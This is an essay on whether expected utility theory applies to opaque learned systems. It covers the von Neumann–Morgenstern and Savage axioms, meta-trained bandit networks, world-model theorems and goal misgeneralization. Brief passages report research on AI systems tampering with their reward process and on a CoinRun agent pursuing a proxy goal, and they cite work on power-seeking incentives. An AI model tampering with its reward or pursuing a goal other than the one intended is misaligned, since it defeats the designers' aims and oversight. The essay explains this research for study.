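# Rational Choice by Machine-Learned Systems Whose Reasons Cannot Be Fully Explained

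## Expected utility, learned systems and opacity

Decision theory studies how choices ought to fit beliefs and aims. Under expected utility theory, its standard form, an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by the probability of that outcome, add up the products, and choose an act with the highest sum. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed this rule for people, who can usually say something about what they want and what they think likely. Many consequential choices now come from machine-learned systems, programs whose behaviour results from adjusting a very large set of numbers against examples or scores. No programmer wrote the rules these programs follow, and often nobody can explain in ordinary terms why they produced one output and not another. It is therefore unclear whether expected utility theory applies to these systems and, if it does,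 what exactly it applies to.

Researchers mostly assume that expected utility theory applies to learned systems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes expected utility maximisation as the standard assumption in machine learning and AI safety about what it means for an agent to take suitable means to its ends. In 2017, two research centres at Cambridge and the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy began a conference series called Decision Theory and the Future of AI. It met in Cambridge, Munich and Canberra before the pandemic stopped a fourth meeting in Beijing, and it led to a special issue of the journal *Synthese*. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021), in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, argue that decision theory supplies the standards by which people evaluate machine decisions. Their open questions range from what a rational decision is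 to how to make a machine's decisions understandable to humans. A joint project of the two universities pursued the same questions from 2020 to 2024, according to LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

### One choice in numbers

Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, uses the example of someone who is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and the sailor puts the chance that it is at 50 per cent. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200 for her, a year on an unsound one has a utility of 20, and a year at home has a utility of 100 whatever the state of the boat. A utility is a number that represents how strongly she prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

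$$EU(A)=\sum_{j} p(S_j)\cdot u(O_j)$$

where $p(S_j)$ is the probability of a state of the world $S_j$ and $u(O_j)$ is the utility of the outcome that $A$ has in that state. Living on the boat comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, staying at home comes to 100, and so she should sail. The margin is thin. The two acts tie when the chance of a sound hull is 80/180, or about 44 per cent, and below that she should stay at home.

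In the earliest versions of the theory, the quantity to maximise was money. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* traces the idea to Blaise Pascal's correspondence with Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer later replaced money with utility. One reason was that most people prefer a certain 100 dollars to an even chance of 50 or 150, which has the same average, and this preference does not seem irrational. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth is its logarithm, which implies that someone whose whole wealth depended on the gamble should value it at about 87 dollars.

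The sailor's utilities were given. One could ask a person for hers, though she might not know them precisely. It may not be possible to ask a trained network, so it is important that an observer can sometimes work out utilities from choices alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An observer offers her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then varies the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, and the utilities of Amsterdam and Cardiff are set at 0 and 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

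### The axioms and what the theorem proves

This measurement assumes that the person evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed, using four axioms, which patterns of preference justify that assumption. Completeness means that, of any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, she ranks some lottery over A and C exactly as high as B. Independence means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, mixing each of them in the same proportion with any third option doesn't change that ranking.

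All four axioms have critics. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but the same people will accept the small risk of being killed crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

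The best-known challenge to the independence axiom is an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves four lotteries, in each of which one ticket drawn from a hundred decides the prize. The chooser compares the first lottery with the second, then the third with the fourth.

| Prize in dollars | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
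| Second lottery | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Third lottery | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Fourth lottery | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people prefer the second lottery to the first because it is safe, and the third to the fourth because neither of those is safe. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. The first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second preference requires it to be smaller. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so people who hold both preferences violate independence by letting that column affect their choice.

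Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, so doubling every number and adding seven gives an equally good one. "Twice as much utility" therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does a comparison between two choosers' numbers, whether they are two people or a person and a machine.

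Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a lottery, but outside gambling they seldom are. In 1954, Leonard Savage started from preferences over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. He showed that if those preferences satisfy his own, longer list of axioms, they fix a probability function as well as a utility function. For example, if someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's result requires a very rich set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in all states of the world. As Thoma remarks, there must then be an act that makes a person very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

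These theorems show that one can describe a chooser who obeys the axioms as an expected utility maximiser, but they do not rule out other descriptions. Buchak cites a construction by the philosopher Lyle Zynda in which an agent has beliefs that break the laws of probability and follows a different rule from expected utility, yet has exactly the preferences of an expected utility maximiser. The theorems also do not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. That requires a further argument, such as the claim that a chooser who breaks them is open to trades that lose money for certain.

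### What a utility function refers to

If a chooser satisfies the axioms, her utility function can be interpreted in two ways. On the as-if reading, it only summarizes what she does, and neither utilities nor probabilities need exist in her. On the realist reading, utilities and probabilities are real states, roughly strengths of desire and degrees of belief, that produce her choices. Some authors use "constructivist" or "behavioural" for views of the as-if kind and "mentalistic" for views of the realist kind.

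Economists in the tradition of revealed preference, which dates from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, hold the as-if reading, on which to prefer one thing to another is to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took this furthest in 2008, in a defence of what they called "mindless economics", on which two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists' evidence is pots and bones, but their theories are about how people lived. Preferences and beliefs may likewise be as real as electrons, which nobody sees directly. A later article, *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, objects that if a belief is whatever plays a certain role between input and behaviour, then a hypothesis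 about beliefs is only a hypothesis about which inputs go with which outputs, and the two camps have little left to disagree about.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the as-if interpretation while accepting that explanations of action should cite desires and beliefs. These explanations use coarse desires, such as the desire for some coffee, whereas the preferences in decision theory range over outcomes that include details such as whether the drinker is running late and whether there is enough left for her flatmate. People who choose without much thought, and many who choose for good reasons, have no attitudes so detailed. She argues for treating the causes of choice as a black box and the theory as one of consistent choice, which then covers habit, impulse and deliberation, as well as the rats and pigeons to which experimenters have successfully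 applied it. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right interpretation depends on the theory's purpose. He favours the realist reading for describing how agents choose, but considers the as-if reading indispensable for saying how they should choose.

Buchak points out that two disputes are mixed together here: whether preferences define the utility function or merely reveal it, and whether the function represents anything psychologically real. Functionalists, for instance, think utility is psychologically real even though its role in preference partly constitutes it. Buchak also notes that the instruction to maximise expected utility can mean either "given the utility function you have, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise".

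The choice between the as-if and realist readings matters for a network in which nobody wrote a utility function. If its choices are intransitive, then on the as-if reading it has no utility function, so it has violated the demand for coherence but cannot have failed to serve its own ends. On the realist reading, it might have definite ends and be bad at pursuing them. An engineer would look for different faults in the two cases. The readings also differ in what they let us predict. On the as-if reading, a utility function summarizes observed choices. That summary is evidence about similar choices, but it gives no special reason to expect the pattern to hold in a new kind of situation. Real internal utilities would give such a reason, provided they continued to produce the network's choices.

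The as-if reading seems the right one to start from, because Thoma's argument needs no theory of what goes on inside the chooser and so applies to networks almost unchanged. It does require the observer's description of the options to match what the chooser registers about them. A language model (a program trained to produce text) that must answer "A" or "B" may respond to the letter instead of the option it stands for. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a check in which both letters stand for the same investment portfolio. A model without this bias should give each letter a probability of one half.

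Evidence for the realist reading has to come from elsewhere, and it is easier to look for in networks than in people because researchers can inspect every number inside a network. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports utility functions that fit the choices of language models, and simple statistical probes that recover those fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. The probes are suggestive, but recovering a quantity from a network's internal activity does not show that the network uses it in choosing.

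### How a policy is learned, and in what sense it is opaque

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scored attempts, is the clearest example of how a pattern of choice can arise without anyone writing it down. Training starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that turn inputs into outputs, are roughly random. The network receives a description of a state and returns a probability for each available action. The system takes one action, the environment moves to a new state, and the designers' scoring rule assigns a reward. An optimisation program then makes small changes to the weights that would have made high-scoring actions more probable. After many repetitions the network scores well, at least in situations like those in its training.

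Training produces a learned policy. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a policy maps the whole history so far, together with a goal, to an action, and adds that real agents are rarely optimal. Neither definition mentions utility. The designers specified a reward for training, but the network usually runs without it afterwards. Whether the trained network pursues reward, or anything else, depends on its weights.

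A system is opaque when nobody can state the grounds for its decisions in terms a person can follow, even if its inputs, outputs and weights are all known. Opacity is different from secrecy. If a bank kept a simple scoring formula secret, a court could fix that by ordering the bank to publish it. If the bank published the weights of a large network, anyone with enough patience could recompute the output and still not know why the network approved one applicant and rejected another.

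Decision theorists have long faced a milder version of this problem. Buchak observes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem made the norm of maximising one's own expected utility usable even for an agent whose utility function is "opaque to her", since an observer can test her preferences without relying on her introspection. Qian and colleagues similarly measure the rationality of trained systems by their behaviour, partly because the training process is "mostly black-box". This method is sound for judging patterns of choice, but it does not reveal the reasons for any single choice.

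### Reasons, criteria and procedures

"Grounds" can mean two things, and the difference matters for what an opaque system lacks. A motivating reason is the consideration that led an agent to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moved anyone. Suppose the sailor cancels her trip because of a horoscope, and the hull is also rotten. The rot is a strong normative reason to stay at home, but it played no part in her decision. In ordinary explanations, the two kinds of reason often coincide. Thoma describes the everyday view that a desire for coffee and the belief that there is coffee in the mug both cause a person to drink and make her drinking reasonable.

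The motivating reasons behind a trained network's choice can differ completely from the normative reasons for it. Opacity hides motivating reasons, and on the as-if reading the network may have none, since nothing inside it has to function as a belief or a desire. Normative reasons are facts about the act and its circumstances, so anyone who can examine those can still find them. A lender that doesn't know what led its model to refuse a loan may still be able to point to unpaid debts that count in favour of refusing.

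A criterion of rational choice, which determines which acts count as rational, differs in a similar way from a decision procedure, which is a way of arriving at such an act. Thoma distinguishes normative from action-guiding uses of expected utility theory and notes that expected utility might be an excellent criterion but a poor procedure, if most people are bad at calculating expected utilities and do better with rules of thumb. She credits Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making across economics and psychology, with making the contrast famous through his distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. A choice is substantively rational when it suits the chooser's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from suitable deliberation.

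Because of this distinction, a learned policy can satisfy the expected utility criterion without calculating an expected utility. In principle, a table that lists the best act for every possible situation could do so. Jens Kipper, a contributor to the *Synthese* issue presented in *Decision Theory and the Future of AI* (Liu, Hartmann and Price 2021), argues that relying on even a perfectly accurate lookup table can be unintelligent, because intelligence requires compressing data. His requirement concerns procedure, so the table would still meet the criterion.

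Researchers also disagree about how much allowance to make for an agent's ignorance and limitations. Qian and colleagues call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value in the environment where the system operates, even when that value is unknown. By that standard, a sailor who reasonably gave her boat even odds and set off with a rotten hull chose irrationally, although she made no mistake by the standard of expected utility. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes more allowance than either standard. It draws on Simon's idea of bounded rationality, on which real agents look for a solution that is good enough, and proposes judging a software agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources available when it made them. Qian and colleagues' objective standard is easier to apply to an opaque system, because one need not know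 what information the system extracted from its input. But it also counts bad luck against the system, and an outside observer of a single decision can find bad luck indistinguishable from bad judgement.

### Three places to apply the rule

The rule "choose whatever has the best expected outcome" can apply to a single output of a system, to the score used to train it, or to the people who decide whether to use it. The sailor's problem is simple enough to show all three. Suppose a firm offers her a network that is given photographs of a hull and outputs either "sail" or "stay", and that it is right for 80 per cent of sound hulls and 80 per cent of unsound ones.

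Her decision whether to follow the network is a deployment decision. If the hull is sound, following the advice gives her an 80 per cent chance of 200 and a 20 per cent chance of 100, or 180 on average. If it is unsound, she has an 80 per cent chance of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of 20, or 84 on average. With even odds on the hull, following the advice averages 132, against 110 for sailing without it, so she should follow the network. The calculation uses the network's error rates and her utilities, but not the network's grounds for its advice.

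That verdict applies to the practice of following the network's advice, and any single piece of advice can still be wrong. Suppose one photograph shows a stain that any surveyor would recognise as rot, and the network advises sailing. Its output is the wrong choice on the evidence it had, but the sailor was still right to use the network if she had no surveyor to ask.

The training objective is the score that training adjusts the system to increase. Suppose that here it was the percentage of correct advice, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. That is nearly right for this sailor, because missing a good year lowers her utility by 100 and sailing on a bad hull lowers it by 80. A second sailor has small children and assigns a utility of minus 900 to a year on an unsound boat, but agrees with the first about everything else. Following the network gives her an expected utility of 0.5 ×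 180 + 0.5 × (−100) = 40, and staying at home gives her 100, so she should ignore the network. Even when it advises sailing, the expected utility of sailing is minus 20 for her. The network, its training and its accuracy are the same for both women, but the deployment decision is different.

Published work tends to address one of these at a time, but Qian and colleagues connect single choices with training. They define the loss of an action as the value of the best action in that state minus the value of the action taken, measured in the environment where the system is used, and they add up the expected losses over a run. Designers usually do not know that environment in advance, so Qian and colleagues estimate the loss from training and bound the difference between the estimate and the loss in use. Part of the difference comes from changes in the environment, and the rest comes from the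 limits of what the algorithm learned from a finite number of episodes. In experiments with a standard algorithm on two small simulated tasks, a taxi on a grid and a walk along a cliff edge, changes in the environment made behaviour less rational by this measure. Training on varied environments made behaviour more rational, as did techniques that keep the learned function simple. These toy problems are weak evidence about a credit model or a language model. The measure also allows the dynamics of the environment, but not the rewards, to change between training and use, so it does not register a loss when the reward leaves out what people care about.

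In the *Synthese* issue, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna studied when a system has an incentive to tamper with the process that computes its reward. Tampering would give the system a high score without achieving anything its designers wanted. In the same issue, Caspar Oesterheld considered a system that maximises the score it receives from an overseer, which calculates expected utilities using its own decision theory. He asked whether the system's behaviour would follow the overseer's decision theory or the system's.

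Theorems about optimal policies do not establish what arbitrary learned policies will do, so inferring a trained system's behaviour from what would be optimal also requires care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) formally defines one action as better than another, relative to a model of the environment and an assignment of values, if its expected value is higher when the same continuation follows both. It treats as a separate empirical question whether a learned system recognises the incentive to take the better action and acts on it.

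Even a reliable system can be far from optimal in a given step, sometimes by design. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action to discover better ones. Qian and colleagues note that one axiomatic account of rational reinforcement learning, by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, classes all such algorithms as irrational. That is fair as a judgment of individual actions, since a random action is seldom the best one available, but it is unreasonable as a judgment of the training design, because random actions are how the system learns which actions are good.

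Opacity causes problems mainly when someone has to decide from test results whether to use a system. The first sailor relies on a figure of 80 per cent. If the firm measured that on fibreglass hulls and hers is wooden, the figure for her boat may be lower, and if it is below about 56 per cent, she would do better to sail on her own estimate. She could ask a surveyor what he looks for and judge whether it applies to wood. Because the network's reasons are opaque, she can only test it on wooden boats or do without it.

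## Networks trained on slot-machine problems

Expected utility theory fits a learned system best when the designers set both the probabilities and the utilities, and someone can calculate the best choice exactly and compare it with what the system does. The two-armed bandit meets both conditions. A player has a limited number of pulls on two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each machine pays one unit with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. With every pull she may win a unit, and she also learns about the machine she pulled, so she has to weigh the next payout against information she could use later.

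### Why an untried machine can be worth more

Suppose the payout probabilities of machines A and B each have a uniform prior, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Then after $s$ payouts and $f$ failures on a machine, the chance that its next pull pays is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$.

The player has two pulls left. Machine A has paid once and failed once, and she has never tried machine B. Each machine has an even chance of paying on the next pull, so a player who considered only that pull would have no preference between them.

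If she pulls B first, she expects half a unit from that pull. Should B pay, its estimated chance rises to 2/3 and she stays with it. Should it fail, its estimate drops to 1/3 and she goes back to A, which is still at 1/2. If she pulls A first, a payout raises A's estimate only to 3/5. A failure lowers it to 2/5, and she then switches to B at 1/2. The two plans are worth

$$\text{B first: } \tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{13}{12}\qquad \text{A first: } \tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{21}{20}$$

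B is better by 1/30 of a unit. One result changes her estimate of B more than it would change her estimate of A, and she can keep choosing B if the result is good or stop if it is bad.

Exploring can be worthwhile even when it means pulling the machine less likely to pay. Suppose she knew that A pays with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half. Two pulls of A are worth $2p$, and trying B first is worth $1/2+1/3+p/2$. These are equal when $p$ is 5/9, so she should try B first if A pays less than about 56 per cent of the time, even though B's first pull pays only 50 per cent of the time. In 1979 John Gittins published a general method based on this kind of comparison, for open-ended play in which later winnings count for steadily less. It gives each machine an index, the payout probability that a fully known machine would need to be equally attractive. Pulling the machine with the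 highest index is optimal.

With more pulls left, the player can reason backwards from the last one. Let $V_n(h)$ be the most she can expect from $n$ remaining pulls after a history $h$, and let $p_a(h)$ be the chance that machine $a$ pays next. Then $V_0$ is zero and

$$V_n(h)=\max_a\Big\{p_a(h)\,[1+V_{n-1}(h,a\text{ pays})]+(1-p_a(h))\,V_{n-1}(h,a\text{ fails})\Big\}$$

A policy that follows this rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected score given the prior. Twenty pulls on two machines can produce about a trillion different histories, but the choice depends only on the number of payouts and failures on each machine, not on their order. Those four counts have 10,626 possible combinations. They are a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant to the choice.

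### How training can stand in for the calculation

A network can learn to play this way without anyone programming the rule. The method is called meta-learning, because training on many tasks produces a system that learns within each new one. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why it works. At the start of each episode, a program draws two payout probabilities from the prior and hides them from the network. As the network plays, its memory carries information from one pull to the next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high winnings more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network uses its memory to learn about each new pair of machines.

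Write $\theta$ for a pair of payout probabilities, $\tau$ for the complete record of an episode and $R(\tau)$ for the winnings in it. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid\theta,\pi)\,R(\tau)$$

This has the same form as the sailor's sum, with a policy in place of an act and winnings in place of utility. No program can try every possible pair of machines, but the average winnings over many sampled episodes approximate $J$, so training that raises the average tends to raise expected utility under the prior.

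The network's input does not include $\theta$, so its choices can depend only on the history. In training episodes where a machine has paid on its only pull so far, its next pull pays about two thirds of the time. A policy that does well on average must act on that frequency, which is also the probability that Bayes's rule gives. As Ortega and colleagues put it, Bayes's rule has already filtered the training data. The network can fit its responses to those data without doing the inference itself.

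They connect this to Savage's theory, from which the Bayes-optimal policy follows. Savage derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences, but the network's "prior" is the frequency with which the designers' program generates each kind of machine, and its policy is optimal only relative to that prior. Suppose someone moves the network to a hall where machine B comes from a poorer batch, so that the right prior for B is the one a player would have after already seeing it fail once. B's first pull now pays with probability 1/3. Pulling A first is worth 1, and pulling B first is worth 5/6. A network that had perfectly learned the uniform prior would still pull B first, and would earn a sixth of a unit less on average than if it had pulled A. Training rewarded that choice, but it would be wrong in this hall, and whoever moved the network there would have made a poor deployment decision.

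The score matters as much as the prior. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to imitate experts who already know the payout probabilities. The network learns to pull each machine with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one, a strategy called Thompson sampling. In the example above, A and B are equally likely to be the better machine, so the network would pull A half the time even though B is worth more. Both kinds of training use the same machines and prior, but only one leads to the policy that expected utility theory recommends.

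The argument also assumes that training finds the best available policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". A network may have too little memory, or its training may stall at a worse policy. Only experiments could show whether real networks come close to the best policy.

### Testing networks against the exact solution

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They chose fourteen tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could calculate. In ten, the network had to predict the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with payouts of zero or one and two with continuously varying payouts. Each episode lasted twenty steps. The networks were recurrent, meaning they pass an internal state from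 each step to the next.

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task and compared them with the exact solutions over 500 episodes. On prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the optimal ones. On slot-machine problems, they compared winnings, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Networks without a recurrent memory, which saw only the last few steps, did far worse, although in some tasks they did nearly as well when their window was as long as the episode.

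Matching behaviour supports only the as-if reading of these networks, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the network and the Bayes-optimal player. They treated both as machines that move between internal states. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be translated into A's so that, given the same inputs, the translated states follow the same sequence as B's and produce the same outputs. In practice, they trained a small additional network to translate the states and measured the errors.

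The Bayes-optimal player simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal player accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than necessary. The optimal predictor keeps only the counts, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can turn one state into two. If so, the network has the right information but hasn't fully learned that the order is irrelevant.

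The less successful direction of translation is more informative about the realist reading. Mikulik and colleagues tested it by writing translated states into the network's memory and looking at the output, which comes closer to showing what the network uses than reading its memory does. The similarity between states is weaker evidence because even untrained networks often scored well on it. This is probably because a large random network sends almost every history to a different place in its memory, so a translator can recover the counts. Training evidently taught these networks to act on information that was partly present before training.

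Both papers predate the present generation of AI systems, and later work has used harder data and other kinds of network. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used sequences of zeros and ones from a source whose bias changes abruptly and without warning, somewhat as a document changes topic. Optimal prediction requires weighing many hypotheses about when the changes happened. They found that several kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models, could closely approximate the known optimal algorithms. They also reduced the theory to two conditions: some setting of the weights must implement the optimal solution, and training must reach that setting. They proved that a model without memory can't in general meet the first condition, however large it is.

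*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) returns to networks that act, adding modules trained to predict future observations. It compares both the networks' behaviour and their internal representations with Bayes-optimal solutions, on the view that good scores alone are weak evidence of what a network has represented. As the title indicates, it concludes that the added modules help.

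These results are good evidence that ordinary training can produce a near-perfect expected utility maximiser, at least when the task is small, the prior is fixed and the reward is a simple count. They may not hold for systems trained in other ways, and language models often choose between gambles incoherently.

### From competence to inner structure

In most real tasks nobody can calculate the optimal policy, so a network can't be compared with it. A series of theorems instead shows that if a system performs well on a wide enough range of tasks, its policy must contain certain information, whatever its architecture. *General agents contain world models* proves the best-known of these, which applies to agents that receive a goal as an input and can see the full state of their environment. Here a world model is an approximation of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads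 to a given next state.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on some fraction of pushes. An observer gives it the goal of correctly committing to one of two outcomes before it pushes the door ten times: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. If the robot chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most $k$" from 7 upwards, the observer can infer that it puts the door's chance of opening at about 70 per cent. The method resembles the one that measured the traveller's utility for Bangkok by varying a lottery until she was indifferent, but it recovers a probability instead of a utility.

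Suppose an agent's chance of achieving any goal made up of at most $n$ successive steps is never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then an observer can extract from its choices an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most 0.1 for an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 steps and a transition that happens half the time. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent would, the bound rises to about 0.14. An agent that is competent over long sequences of steps must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. The observer needs only the agent's choices, not its weights, and so can find out something about what an opaque system has learned without explaining how it works.

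For rare events, the bound allows a smaller absolute error, but one that is much larger relative to the probability. If a transition has a probability of 1 per cent, the same optimal agent's model can be wrong by almost 2 percentage points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. That is a serious gap if the event is an accident. *General agents contain world models* also proves that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

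The theorem requires the agent to do reasonably well on every goal, which is demanding. In an experiment with a small random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extraction method still recovered a fairly accurate model, because the agents did well on average.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, provides a theory for this case. He reduces prediction to bets. The agent bets for or against an event with probability $u$, and the margin $m$ is the distance between $u$ and one half. If the agent places the worse bet with probability $w$, its regret, measured as a fraction of the best achievable chance of success, is

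$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If an event has a probability of 80 per cent, always betting on it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An agent that bets the wrong way one time in ten succeeds 74 per cent of the time, which is a regret of 7.5 per cent. A wrong bet adds more regret when the margin, the distance of the probability from 50 per cent, is large, so an agent with low average regret can't make many wrong bets of this kind. If average regret over all bets is 3 per cent, and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.3, the agent bets wrongly on at most 8 per cent of that half, on average.

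Nayebi's approach also covers agents that see only part of their situation, a case that *General agents contain world models* left open. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. An agent that stores both histories as the same memory must bet the same way after each, so it does badly after at least one. An agent with low regret must therefore store them differently. For example, a bandit player who has just seen B pay needs to know whether nine failures came before that payout. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that must work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same point, a nearly optimal agent must remember something that distinguishes them.

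Nayebi also shows that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, up to relabelling, if neither stores more than the tests require. Mikulik and colleagues' networks suggest that this condition might often fail. They behaved almost optimally but seemed to remember the order of coin tosses, which was irrelevant to the task.

### What competence does not reveal

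An agent has to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test. Yamin and colleagues treat two environments as equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, however much their dynamics differ. Memory that separates environments requiring different actions need not contain a model of either. To recover a model from the memory, they must add goals that directly test the next step and assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve those goals.

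An agent that always bets on an event chooses correctly whether the event's probability is 60 or 90 per cent, and Nayebi proves that simple bets can't in general distinguish such cases. He estimates the probability by offering the agent a choice between the event and lotteries with known chances. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. Knowing each machine's payout probability is still not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether machine A would have paid on a pull on which machine B failed.

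The theorems also do not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. In *General agents contain world models*, the model is information that an observer can extract from the policy, and the agent might have arrived at the policy in some other way. This is still more than Savage's theorem offers. One may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, as the same paper points out, but the fit would not be evidence of what the agent had learned.

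A world model is also different from a utility function. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* derives the model from a policy and a goal. Because the observer supplies the goal, they learn nothing about what the agent would pursue if left to itself. Two agents could know the same things about a building while one tries to keep the doors shut and the other tries to open them.

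### When reward and aim come apart

There is little reason to ask what the bandit networks pursue, because they were scored only on winnings and nothing else in their environment tracked winnings. If the designers had added a lamp that lit up with every payout, a policy of seeking payouts and one of seeking the lamp would have earned the same score in every episode. No amount of such training could favour one policy over the other, and finding out which one a network had learned would require disconnecting the lamp from the payouts.

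Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a case of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent received its reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When tested on levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, a goal that had only coincided with the reward in training.

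Running to the right earned the agent as much reward as seeking the coin in every training level, so both policies could be optimal under the training objective. On the as-if reading, a utility function for coins and one for reaching the right-hand end summarise the training behaviour equally well, and only the new levels distinguish them. Even so, the agent may not have had an aim, since a habit of moving right whenever the way is clear would look much the same. A world model would not have helped, because an agent can represent the coin's location and have no tendency to collect it.

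The usual reply is that the training was too narrow. Langosco and colleagues themselves found that placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. Ignoring the coin then lowers the agent's expected return. If the coin is off the direct route in 2 per cent of levels, for example, an agent that ignores it loses up to 2 per cent of the available reward, and training can correct this behaviour. This fits the theorems well, since a competent agent has to distinguish the coin from the end of the level once its tasks depend on the difference.

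The reply is sound, but it relies on the designers knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. A large, varied training set may contain very many coincidences, and when the system is opaque, designers can't simply inspect the weights to find which ones it has picked up. Ortega and colleagues raise a related worry. They show that learning within memory can arise unintentionally in a network trained on a single long stream of data, and that designers then cannot easily control what the network learns to do.

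How much wider training helps also depends on how often the separating cases occur. If the coin were out of place in one level in ten thousand, ignoring the coin would reduce the reward by at most 0.01 per cent, a difference that could easily go unnoticed amid the random variation between training episodes. A high average score therefore gives the least assurance about cases that are rare in training but serious to get wrong in use, and designers have to test these cases deliberately.

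## Language models choosing between gambles and budgets

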